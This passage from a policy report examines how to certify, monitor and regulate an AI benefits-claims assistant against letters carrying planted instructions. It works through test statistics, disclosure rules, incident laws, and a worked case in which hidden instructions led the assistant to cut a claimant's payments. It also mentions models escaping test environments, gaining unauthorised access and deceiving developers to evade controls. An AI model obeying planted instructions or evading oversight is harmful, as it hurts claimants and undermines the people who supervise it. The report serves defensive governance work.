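| Continuous testing | Can catch unannounced changes and some new attacks | Needs fresh attacks and a clear rule for acting on the results |

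A short expiry period costs little to administer, but the repeated assessments are expensive. If a full assessment costs $60,000, a certificate that lasts six months costs $120,000 a year, compared with $15,000 a year for one that lasts four years. A small contractor might leave the market, while a large one could spread the cost over many customers.

Re-testing systems when they change directs money to where something has happened, but it can discourage useful changes. A contractor that must wait three weeks for a new test may leave a known weakness open until then. The scheme should let it install an urgent fix at once, run a set list of old attacks the same day and complete the full test within a month. Changes to the model, tools or filters should require the full test. For small changes to the wording of the instructions, the set list may be enough, provided the certifier checks a sample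 of these changes more thoroughly.

Testers could check a system continuously by using dummy claimants whose records affect nobody. Suppose a tester sends 20 new planted letters a day, and each succeeds or fails independently. If an update raises the success rate to 5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one letter will work on the first day, and a 95% chance within three days. If the rate rises only to 0.5%, reaching a 95% chance takes about a month.

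The scheme also needs a limit on how many attacks can succeed before a certificate is suspended or withdrawn. An assistant that lets through 0.1% of test letters would still let through about seven of the 7,300 sent in a year, and a certificate withdrawn each time would be useless. One option would be to suspend the certificate if more than three letters succeed out of 600, which is about a month of testing. An assistant with a 0.1% rate would exceed this limit in about one month in 300, while one with a 1% rate would exceed it in about 85% of months.

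For the benefits assistant, the best arrangement combines all three methods: an expiry date after six months, a new test after any important change, and daily letters in between. A product that can do less harm could have a certificate that lasts longer and fewer letters. The certifier should also be able to suspend a certificate as soon as someone demonstrates a serious new attack, without waiting for the monthly count.

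### An honest certificate for the benefits assistant

A certifier could word the certificate as follows. The standard, dates and results are invented.

> This certificate of resistance to manipulation covers only Benefits assistant 4.2, with the model version, instructions, tools, filters and settings listed in the attached record. The assistant meets version 1 of the Joint Benefits Offices' Standard for Claims Assistants. The certificate concerns attacks by an outsider who can send 20 letters and 1,000 chat messages in a month, has $1,000, can use any AI tool sold to the public and knows the general design of the defences. From 1 to 28 February 2027, an accredited laboratory sent the assistant 2,000 new planted letters, and 20 specialists ran separate month-long campaigns within the attacker's limits, adapting their attacks to the assistant's replies. Two letters produced the change the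 attacker wanted, and neither wording worked on more than one of 20 other case files. One campaign succeeded, at a cost of $640. The assistant drafted correctly from 483 of 500 ordinary letters. The laboratory is 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of similar letters, and fewer than 22% of similar campaigns, would succeed. As a condition of use, a second caseworker must approve any change of payee and any draft that stops a payment. The tests did not cover letters in languages other than English, attacks by staff or suppliers, theft of the model, or kinds of attack first discovered after 28 February 2027. This certificate does not guarantee that attacks will fail. It expires on 10 September 2027, or on the day anyone changes the model, tools or filters without the certifier's approval. The certifier will suspend it if more than three of 600 monitoring letters succeed. The public register shows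 its current status.

The 0.5% figure allows for similarities between letters, using the correction described earlier, with families of ten and a correlation of 0.1. At that rate, someone who sends 20 letters in a month has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. The office needs this estimate to decide how carefully caseworkers should check the drafts.

The certificate also discloses the successful campaign, which a simple pass would not show. It omits the wording that worked, which the certifier should send to the contractor and the office. The contractor could display a small badge on its website if the badge linked to the full certificate. In the EU, this voluntary certificate would not create a presumption of compliance with Article 15, but the contractor could include the test results in its own assessment.

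### Signs of a failing scheme

Scheme owners should publish enough information for outsiders to notice these problems:

- Nobody fails. A scheme that has assessed 200 products without refusing or withdrawing a certificate may have a standard that everyone already met.
- Certificates name a product but no version, so the contractor can keep using one after replacing the model.
- Laboratories use the same attacks year after year, so contractors can learn the test.
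- Withdrawn certificates disappear from the register. The EU's proposal would avoid this by having ENISA's website list suspended, withdrawn and expired certificates alongside valid ones.
- Contractors postpone security fixes until their certificates are due for renewal.
- Buyers treat the certificate as a reason to drop their own precautions, for example by cancelling the second caseworker's approval.
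- Almost nobody applies, perhaps because assessment costs too much or buyers never ask for it.
- Attackers succeed against certified products as often as against similar uncertified ones. This would be the strongest evidence of failure, but only if firms report successful attacks.

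## Requiring disclosure and reports after deployment

Nobody can tell whether certified products resist attacks better than uncertified ones unless firms report successful attacks. Firms are reluctant to report them, and detailed reports can help future attackers. A disclosure rule therefore needs to specify who receives which information, and when.

### Who needs to know what

| Reader | What they need | Example for the benefits assistant |
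|---|---|---|
| The public | Intended use, kinds of attack tested, results and known limits | Two of 2,000 planted letters worked, and nobody tested letters in other languages |
| Deployers | The configuration tested and the remaining risks | Which filters must stay on, and which drafts need a second approval |
| Regulators | Full test records | Every attack tried, its result and what the contractor did about it |
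| A closed circle of defenders | Working attacks | The exact wording of a letter that changed a payment |

A claimants' advice centre can judge the assistant from the public entry without learning how to attack it. The office that uses the assistant also needs to know which configuration the testers attacked, because the results hold only for that configuration. A regulator needs the complete records to find any failures that a contractor left out of its summary. Only people who can fix a weakness, or check other systems for it, need the working attack.

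Existing laws require some of this disclosure. Under the Illinois General Assembly's act and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report lists the release date, the languages and types of output supported, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Illinois asks for those summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare developers. But neither state asks for an attack success rate, so a developer could comply without mentioning planted instructions.

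The AI Act gives deployers more information. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to state in its instructions the level of robustness and cybersecurity it tested, and any known circumstances that could reduce that level. The provider must also keep signed test reports that authorities can request. These duties apply to the benefits assistant from December 2027. Until then, the office has to ask for the same information in its contract.

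### Openness and its use to attackers

Publishing a working attack on a language system can do more damage than publishing an ordinary software flaw, because anyone can copy the attack's wording into a letter, while turning a description of a software flaw into a break-in often takes skill. Software makers can usually fix a flaw with an update, but retraining a model may only make the attack work less often. The same wording may also work on other firms' products.

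Secrecy also has drawbacks. Other benefits offices cannot check their assistants for a weakness they have never heard of, and the contractor has less reason to fix it quickly. Attackers with automated tools may find the wording anyway.

Delaying publication helps if the delay has an end date. Suppose 40 offices use the assistant, and 30 can install a fix within two weeks but the other ten need two months. Publishing after two weeks would expose those ten offices. Waiting two months would protect them but leave users of similar products unwarned for six more weeks. Since no complete remedy exists, a contractor allowed to wait for one might never publish. A reasonable default is to publish after 90 days unless a regulator grants an extension.

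Redaction can shorten the wait, because a notice can describe the kind of document that carried the attack, the change it caused, how often it worked and which versions it affected without printing the attack's wording. But firms might also redact whatever embarrasses them, as with audit reports. Illinois and New York require developers to keep the unredacted information for five years, which deters such redactions only if officials sometimes ask to see it. A regulator could check a random sample of redactions each year.

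### Incident duties compared

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
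| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | A vulnerability that a malicious actor has exploited, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | The national incident response team and ENISA | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later |
| California | A "critical safety incident" | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York | A "critical safety incident" | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
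| Illinois | A "critical safety incident" | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours |

All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The deadlines are not directly comparable because they run from different events. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Illinois's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same test but offers an alternative of 72 hours from a "determination" that one occurred. A developer could argue that meeting either deadline is enough, and then delay the determination. Illinois's clause is the better one to copy because it doesn't offer this alternative.

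The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report in stages because little information is available early on. They must give a warning within 24 hours, even if they do not yet understand the attack, and submit the final report on a vulnerability within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. These duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market.

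Article 73 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act is not yet much use to claimants. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties. The contractor probably owes no reports under it before December 2027, even though the Act's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the start date.

### Whether one planted letter counts

Suppose a letter from a claimant's former employer contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant drafts a cut in the claimant's payments.

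Under the AI Act, the contractor has nothing to report if a caseworker spots the error, because nobody suffers harm. If the caseworker approves the draft, that approval does not excuse the contractor, because the definition covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly". But the contractor could argue that one reduced payment is not "serious harm". A letter that extracted another claimant's file would be easier to classify as reportable, since data protection law protects a fundamental right.

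The Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to require a report, if it covers the assistant, which is doubtful for a purely online service. The Act requires a report when a malicious actor exploits a vulnerability, whether or not harm results, so the letter would count even if the caseworker caught it. However, the contractor would have to concede that obeying a planted instruction is a vulnerability, and a successful attack by a good-faith tester would not trigger the duty to report.

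The letter almost certainly doesn't count in the three states, even if the contractor's supplier is a frontier developer. Their laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- tampering with, access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
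- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Under this list, the theft of a frontier model's weights does not have to be reported until someone is hurt, which seems too late for a reporting requirement meant to give warning.

Any reporting trigger based on harm misses attacks that people catch before they cause harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. But if caseworkers catch nine out of ten manipulated drafts, a harm trigger produces at most one report for every ten successful attacks. The authority would miss most of the attacks, and an office with careful caseworkers might send no reports.

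A better rule would also cover near misses, meaning attacks on a live system that changed its output before someone stopped them. To limit the number of reports, the rule could let firms report each new technique once, in a monthly batch. The short deadlines would still apply to attacks that reach a claimant's record.

Legislators should also say what happens after a report. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require neither a particular investigation nor the preservation of particular evidence. The AI Act is stricter. It requires the provider to investigate and, until the provider has informed the authorities, forbids changes to the system that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This can conflict with the need for a quick fix, but the contractor can comply and still fix the system quickly if it saves a copy of the system's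 settings, the letter, the retrieved guidance and the resulting draft. It also needs its supplier to keep the old model version available, because investigators cannot repeat the attack without it.

### California's first year

California's law has applied since January 2026, longer than the other two laws. Developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers also use the portal to send summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state must review developers' incident reports but only "may" review those from the public, such as a warning from an advice centre.

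It is too early to judge how much the law has revealed. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated figures is not due until January 2027. New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. If the summaries contain only totals, defenders will learn little from them. The states should at least report which kinds of attack succeeded, and they could do so without naming a firm.

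*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the fullest study of how to carry out the law. It describes the law as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policies and late ones may leave people exposed. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and it gives the government ways to check what they say. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state used as a basis for the law.

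Singer and colleagues find that much still depends on decisions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. They conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In the year after the law passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent. They also disclose that contributors to the study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports. These contributors know the subject well, but some now have a stake in how the state applies the law.

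The state seems to agree that the reporting duty is too narrow. Eight days after the study came out, the Governor of California announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Many would probably fall outside the four triggers because nobody was physically hurt. The recommendations are not law, and the announcement does not mention near misses in products like the benefits assistant.

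### Handling a reported flaw

Coordinated disclosure is meant to start earlier than incident duties, which begin once something has gone wrong. An outsider who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before making it public. According to Woolslayer, ETSI's baseline standard calls for developers to publish a reporting policy, notify the organisations that operate their systems, supply fixes where possible and have a fallback plan for models they cannot easily update.

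A useful report identifies the version, the date, the channel of attack, the unwanted result, and the number of tries and successes. The counts matter because a language model's answers can vary from one try to the next. If an attack works 5% of the time and the contractor repeats it ten times, there is a 60% chance that every try fails and the contractor wrongly dismisses the report. The contractor needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

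The contractor then has to decide how urgent the flaw is and who can fix it. Running the attack with another model, and again with the filters off, helps show whether the fault lies in the model or in the contractor's additions. If the model is at fault, the supplier's other customers are probably exposed, and some other suppliers' models may have the same flaw.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures for this problem: standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for testers, disclosure programmes at AI firms that accept more than conventional security bugs, and shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it affects. The shared infrastructure would help the contractor most, since the contractor can't know which other products a wording might defeat.

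Sharing an attack widely makes a leak more likely. If 30 organisations receive a working attack and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 45%. A coordinator should therefore test the attack on other firms' models itself where it can, give the attack's wording only to the affected firms, and send everyone else a description of what to look for in their logs.

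### Protecting outside testers

People who look for flaws without a contract take a legal risk. A student who plants an instruction in a letter to see whether an AI assistant obeys it may break the supplier's terms of use, and perhaps a law against computer misuse. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that this risk discourages research that the public needs. Terms written to stop misuse also forbid the tests that would reveal it, and companies with access programmes choose who examines their products.

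The proposed remedy has two parts. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. In a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to close their accounts for such testing. Either an independent party selects the researchers, or the company offers an appeals process to those it suspends. The technical safe harbour matters because a company can end a research project by closing an account, without going to court.

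One objection to protecting testers is that a thief who gets caught will claim to be a researcher. The protection should therefore depend on conduct, which would exclude someone who diverted a real payment and told nobody. A tester would qualify by using dummy accounts where they exist, stopping once the flaw is clear, keeping no personal data and reporting promptly.

A test on a live benefits system could hurt a claimant even if the tester means well. The benefits office can reduce that risk by offering outsiders a copy of the assistant with invented case files. Companies also worry that they will receive too many poor reports, many of them written by AI. Requiring each report to include counts and a saved example would filter out some of these, but someone would still have to read the rest.

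Government protections for researchers mostly cover conventional security research. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it is unclear how far it covers tests for problems such as biased answers. Since 2023 Belgium has protected people who look for security flaws without permission, if they do no more than necessary, report quickly and don't publish without the national cybersecurity centre's agreement. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety research from a ban on bypassing technical locks, partly because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' terms of use.

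Some firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise not to sue researchers who follow their security disclosure policies. Only some of these promises cover jailbreaks, and a firm can withdraw them. The American state laws protect some employees who raise concerns, except New York's, which has no whistleblower provisions according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The laws give outside testers a portal for reporting incidents but no comparable protection.

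A statute protecting testers would be more dependable than company promises, because one company's promise doesn't bind another. Even if the contractor allowed a test, the model's supplier could still suspend or sue the tester. Until such a law exists, the benefits office can require the contractor to publish a safe harbour and to obtain a matching promise from its supplier.

### One flaw, from discovery to re-test

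Suppose that in March 2028, when the EU's duties for high-risk systems apply, a volunteer at a claimants' advice centre tests the assistant with one of the office's dummy claimants. Three of 20 letters with a hidden instruction cause the assistant to draft a lower weekly payment. The volunteer stops testing and sends the contractor the letters, drafts and counts that evening.

The next day, the contractor gets the same result in nine of 60 tries. It saves the version and the logs, and the office holds every draft that changes an amount for a second caseworker. The office searches three months of drafts and finds four real letters with the same trick. Caseworkers had rejected three of the drafts but approved one, which cost a claimant $30 a week for six weeks. The office repays the $180 and tells the claimant what happened.

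The volunteer's test was not a reportable event, but the real letters may be. If the Cyber Resilience Act covers the assistant, the contractor must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about them. $180 may or may not be "serious harm" under the AI Act, so the contractor should report the case within 15 days and let the authority decide. It has no duty to report to the American states. The office hears about it first, because its contract requires notice of every successful attack within a day.

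Within a week, the contractor finds that the weakness is in the model. The model's supplier confirms this and discovers that the wording also works on a rival's model. A coordinator gives the rival the letters and sends other benefits offices a description of the suspicious drafts.

The contractor's fix is ordinary code that blocks any new amount without a matching figure in the official case file. The office pays testers who know how the fix works to write 300 new letters, because resending the original 20 would not show whether the fix works on other wording. Two succeed, both by getting the assistant to copy a false figure into the case file first. The contractor closes that route, and another 300 new letters all fail. The assistant also drafts correctly from 486 of 500 ordinary letters, compared with 488 before the fix, so the office lifts the hold.

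Ninety days after the volunteer's report, the contractor publishes a notice with the dates, the versions affected, the test counts and the one claimant's loss. The notice leaves out the wording of the letters because the rival has not finished its own fix. The office adds the 20 original letters and the two that got past the first fix to the tests it runs after every update.

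## Giving firms reasons to comply

The contractor in that example fixed the weakness and published a notice about its failure. A less scrupulous contractor could have saved money by thanking the volunteer and doing nothing. Governments can change that incentive with fines, purchasing rules, liability, insurance, public testing or negotiated promises. For a small supplier like this one, the terms of its contract will probably matter more than the fines in the AI Act.

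### The fines

Article 99 of the AI Act sets each maximum fine as a fixed sum and as a share of the firm's worldwide turnover in the previous year.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as the banned systems that produce intimate images | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15 | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information given to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |

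The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large firm and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. Authorities cannot fine anyone for weak defences in a high-risk system until the duties begin in December 2027. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so the benefits office may face no fine.

The maximum penalty for misleading an authority is at most half the maximum for the weakness itself. Regulators will learn of many weaknesses from firms' own records, so a country borrowing this scale should punish concealment at least as heavily as the weakness.

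California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Large frontier developers have yearly revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### When a fine is worth avoiding

Suppose compliance costs a large provider €600,000 a year, and the fine for non-compliance is €15 million. The expected yearly penalty is the chance of being fined that year multiplied by the fine. At a 5% chance, that is €750,000, so complying is cheaper. At 2%, it is €300,000, and a firm that cared only about money would take the risk. Complying and not complying cost the same at 4%.

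| Situation | Expected yearly penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a €15 million fine | €750,000 | Comply |
| 2% chance of a €15 million fine | €300,000 | Take the risk |
| 5% chance of a €5 million fine, because the regulator is lenient | €250,000 | Take the risk |
| 2% chance of a €60 million fine, for a firm with €2 billion in turnover | €1.2 million | Comply |
| 5% chance of a €300,000 fine, for a small firm with €10 million in turnover | €15,000 | Take the risk |

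If an authority inspects one system in ten, detects half of the weak systems it inspects, and fines 40% of the firms it catches, a firm with a weak system has a 2% chance of being fined. Inspecting one system in four would raise that chance to 5% without any change in the law. Hiring inspectors may therefore encourage compliance more than raising the maximum fine, which regulators seldom impose.

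The calculation also assumes that a compliant firm never pays a fine. If good defences only reduce the chance of a fine from 5% to 1%, they save the firm €600,000 a year in expected fines, which is exactly what they cost.

A firm could also pay for documents that make it look compliant. Suppose inspectors only read files, and €100,000 spent on well-written documents would reduce the chance of a fine from 5% to 1%. The firm's expected cost, including any fine, would be €250,000, far less than the €600,000 for real defences. But if inspectors attacked the system themselves, the documents would not reduce the chance of a fine, and the expected cost would rise to €850,000.

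The last row of the table applies to the benefits assistant's contractor if its turnover is €10 million. Even if the contractor were certain to be fined, the €300,000 fine would cost it less than a €600,000 compliance programme. The lower maximum is defensible, because a €15 million fine would bankrupt the contractor and leave the office without a supplier. But it means that fines alone will hardly influence small firms. An order to take the product off the market would worry the contractor more, since it could end most of its sales.

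### New York City's hiring law

New York City requires audits but has done little to enforce the requirement. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or employees to have an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify the people affected. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations could cost an employer more than $500,000.

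For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because its requirements cover only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that has no such tool.

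The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years, and 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases in the same companies.

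The law deals with bias rather than attacks, but its main weakness, reliance on complaints, would also affect a robustness law. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, especially if the employer has not sent the notice, so few were likely to complain. Claimants would find it just as hard to tell that a planted letter had reduced their payments. A regulator should therefore keep a public register of covered systems, require firms that claim an exemption to explain it in writing, and choose systems to test without waiting for complaints.

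### What other industries found

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It identified four elements of an effective regime: clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, enforcement, and an institution with the authority, money and expertise to run the regime.

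The failures they describe show that a regime can have all four on paper and still work badly. From 2010 to 2023, the office that enforces American health-data rules lost 30% of its investigative staff and at one point had 60 investigators, while complaints and breaches rose sharply. The chemical industry's regulator did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and its legal authority expired in 2023. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, so firms with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

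The electricity industry began with voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow. The industry's own standards body then asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

Mitch and colleagues propose three models for AI developers and compare them with self-regulation supported by government advice.

| Approach | What motivates firms | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
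|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Graduated penalties, suspension and public disclosure | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Access to government contracts | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Reputation | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Market forces | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. There is little public data on how secure the regulated firms are, and the study reaches no firm conclusion about which regime works best. The study is mainly about protecting frontier models from theft and misuse, so "security" in the table does not mean resistance to planted letters. The "high" likelihood of compliance in the first row also depends on a regulator checking, since New York's law was compulsory and that alone did not secure high compliance.

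### Purchasing conditions

A purchasing condition avoids the problem of small, unlikely fines, because the buyer already has the money and can test the product. Suppose the benefits office pays the contractor €4 million a year and holds back 10% until the assistant passes an unannounced test. If a poorly defended assistant would fail nine times in ten, the contractor's expected loss is €360,000, compared with €15,000 under the AI Act. Defences costing €200,000 a year would then pay for themselves.

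Firms need approval from FedRAMP, the American government's security authorisation programme for cloud services, to sell those services to federal agencies, which gives them a strong reason to comply. But the programme has struggled to keep up with applications, and Mitch and colleagues report that some agencies responded to the delays by using services without authorisation. Long queues hurt small suppliers most, because they have fewer other customers to support them while they wait. A benefits office could reduce the burden by paying for the first test and charging the contractor only for repeats after a failure.

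Some purchasing rules depend on a model's origin instead of its performance. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two U.S. House committees published a report that recommends barring Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from federal contract work, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The report compares the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American network operators adopted because it was cheap and later had to remove at great cost.

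There is a reasonable argument for such a rule. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Testers can easily miss a backdoor, so a clean test result does not fully address the concerns of a buyer who distrusts the supplier's government.

But a ban based on origin doesn't show that the permitted models resist attacks. The contractor could replace a Chinese model with an American one that obeys planted letters more often, and the assistant would meet the rule while becoming less safe. The ban would also be costly for small firms that chose Chinese models for their price. The House Homeland Security Committee itself finds that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. A government that adopts an origin rule because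 of espionage concerns should still require the same attack test of every model it permits.

### Liability, safe harbours and insurance

Liability makes a firm pay the people it harms, without needing an inspector. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A court can take cybersecurity into account when deciding whether a product was defective. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so a claimant whose rent money stops because of a planted letter would have to rely on other law.

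It is too early to know what effect the directive will have, but American firms already take the threat of lawsuits seriously. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of the AI company Hugging Face that involved its models. A large breach can attract lawyers, but few people would sue over $180, the amount one claimant lost in the earlier example. The office could solve this by requiring automatic compensation in the contract, perhaps the lost amount plus €500, whenever an attack changes a payment.

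Liability can also discourage testing, because a record of successful attacks may help someone sue. A legal safe harbour can reduce this risk by protecting firms that look for their own weaknesses. Texas provides one in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. A firm can defend itself against the state by showing that it discovered its violation through adversarial testing. The act forbids only a short list of uses, so this defence would not help the contractor with a planted letter, but another legislature could write a broader defence. A firm should lose the protection if it finds a weakness and does not fix it.

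A safe harbour that depended only on holding a certificate would be worse, because the contractor would have no legal reason to do more after passing. It would also favour large firms, which can more easily afford certificates.

Insurers can charge a yearly premium to cover a firm's liability risk. Since 2025, the start-up Armilla has offered policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses from malfunctioning AI tools. Other insurers have chosen not to cover such losses. Verisk, which writes standard insurance terms, has offered American insurers wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026.

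Even well-priced insurance may be a weak incentive. Suppose the contractor insures against a €2 million compensation bill, and good defences reduce its yearly probability from 3% to 1%. The expected yearly loss falls from €60,000 to €20,000, so the insurer can offer a discount of about €40,000, only a fifth of what the defences cost. An insurer can have more influence by refusing to cover an untested system. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a study for the British think-tank RUSI, found that conventional cyber insurance had done little to improve security practice. Compulsory insurance would also be hard on small firms, because insurers have few past claims to help them set a fair price and may charge extra for the uncertainty.

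### Public testing and subsidies

A government can also make compliance cheaper. If it costs €400,000 to write and maintain a good set of secret attacks on claims assistants, one contractor may not be able to afford it, but 40 contractors sharing a public laboratory would pay €10,000 each. The AI Act requires member states to offer "regulatory sandboxes", where firms can develop and test systems under an authority's supervision, and small firms normally pay nothing for access. It is too early to tell whether this makes products harder to attack.

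American federal policy includes some help for small organisations, though not for this purpose. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to make cybersecurity tools more accessible to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also directs officials to look for grant money to develop AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. These measures are mostly about using AI to defend ordinary software, rather than defending AI systems from planted instructions.

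The same order, signed on 2 June 2026, is the basis of the American programme for testing models before release. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The programme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

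The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended briefings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), attendees say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. It excludes open models and seems likely to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

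The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, was already testing models under separate agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

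Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This makes sense for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a bank, because filters would hide what the model can do. But such a test cannot show how well the filters work. As far as their published documents show, neither programme tests finished products with their tools, letters and databases.

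Government testing can still lead to better defences. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes earlier work in which the centre found ways around Anthropic's safety mechanisms, which the company then fixed. This is the clearest evidence that government testing has changed a product, though it is a single case. The centre also has relevant expertise, since it took part in the public competition on indirect prompt injection described earlier. But it has no permanent legal standing, and its previous director held the post for four days.

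The secrecy of the August framework also limits its effect on firms. AI Governance Weekly (2026) points out that the White House has published no pass marks and no consequences for developers that decline to take part. It sensibly proposes judging the programme by whether, by mid-2027, any developer has publicly delayed or changed a model because of a result. The tasks should stay secret, but the government could publish the number of models tested, the kinds of weakness found and how many of them have been fixed.

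The framework costs small firms nothing directly, but it may put them at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that only the big companies have read the rules, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. If buyers start treating a government review as a sign of quality, small developers won't know how to qualify for one.

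### Voluntary promises

Voluntary agreements are quick to make because they need no legislation. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would have people inside and outside the company attack their models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the promises to models more powerful than any then available, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights. Companies may do more than they disclose, so these scores could understate compliance, but buyers cannot rely on undisclosed precautions.

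In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It calls for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by a committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but accepts that it leaves questions open.

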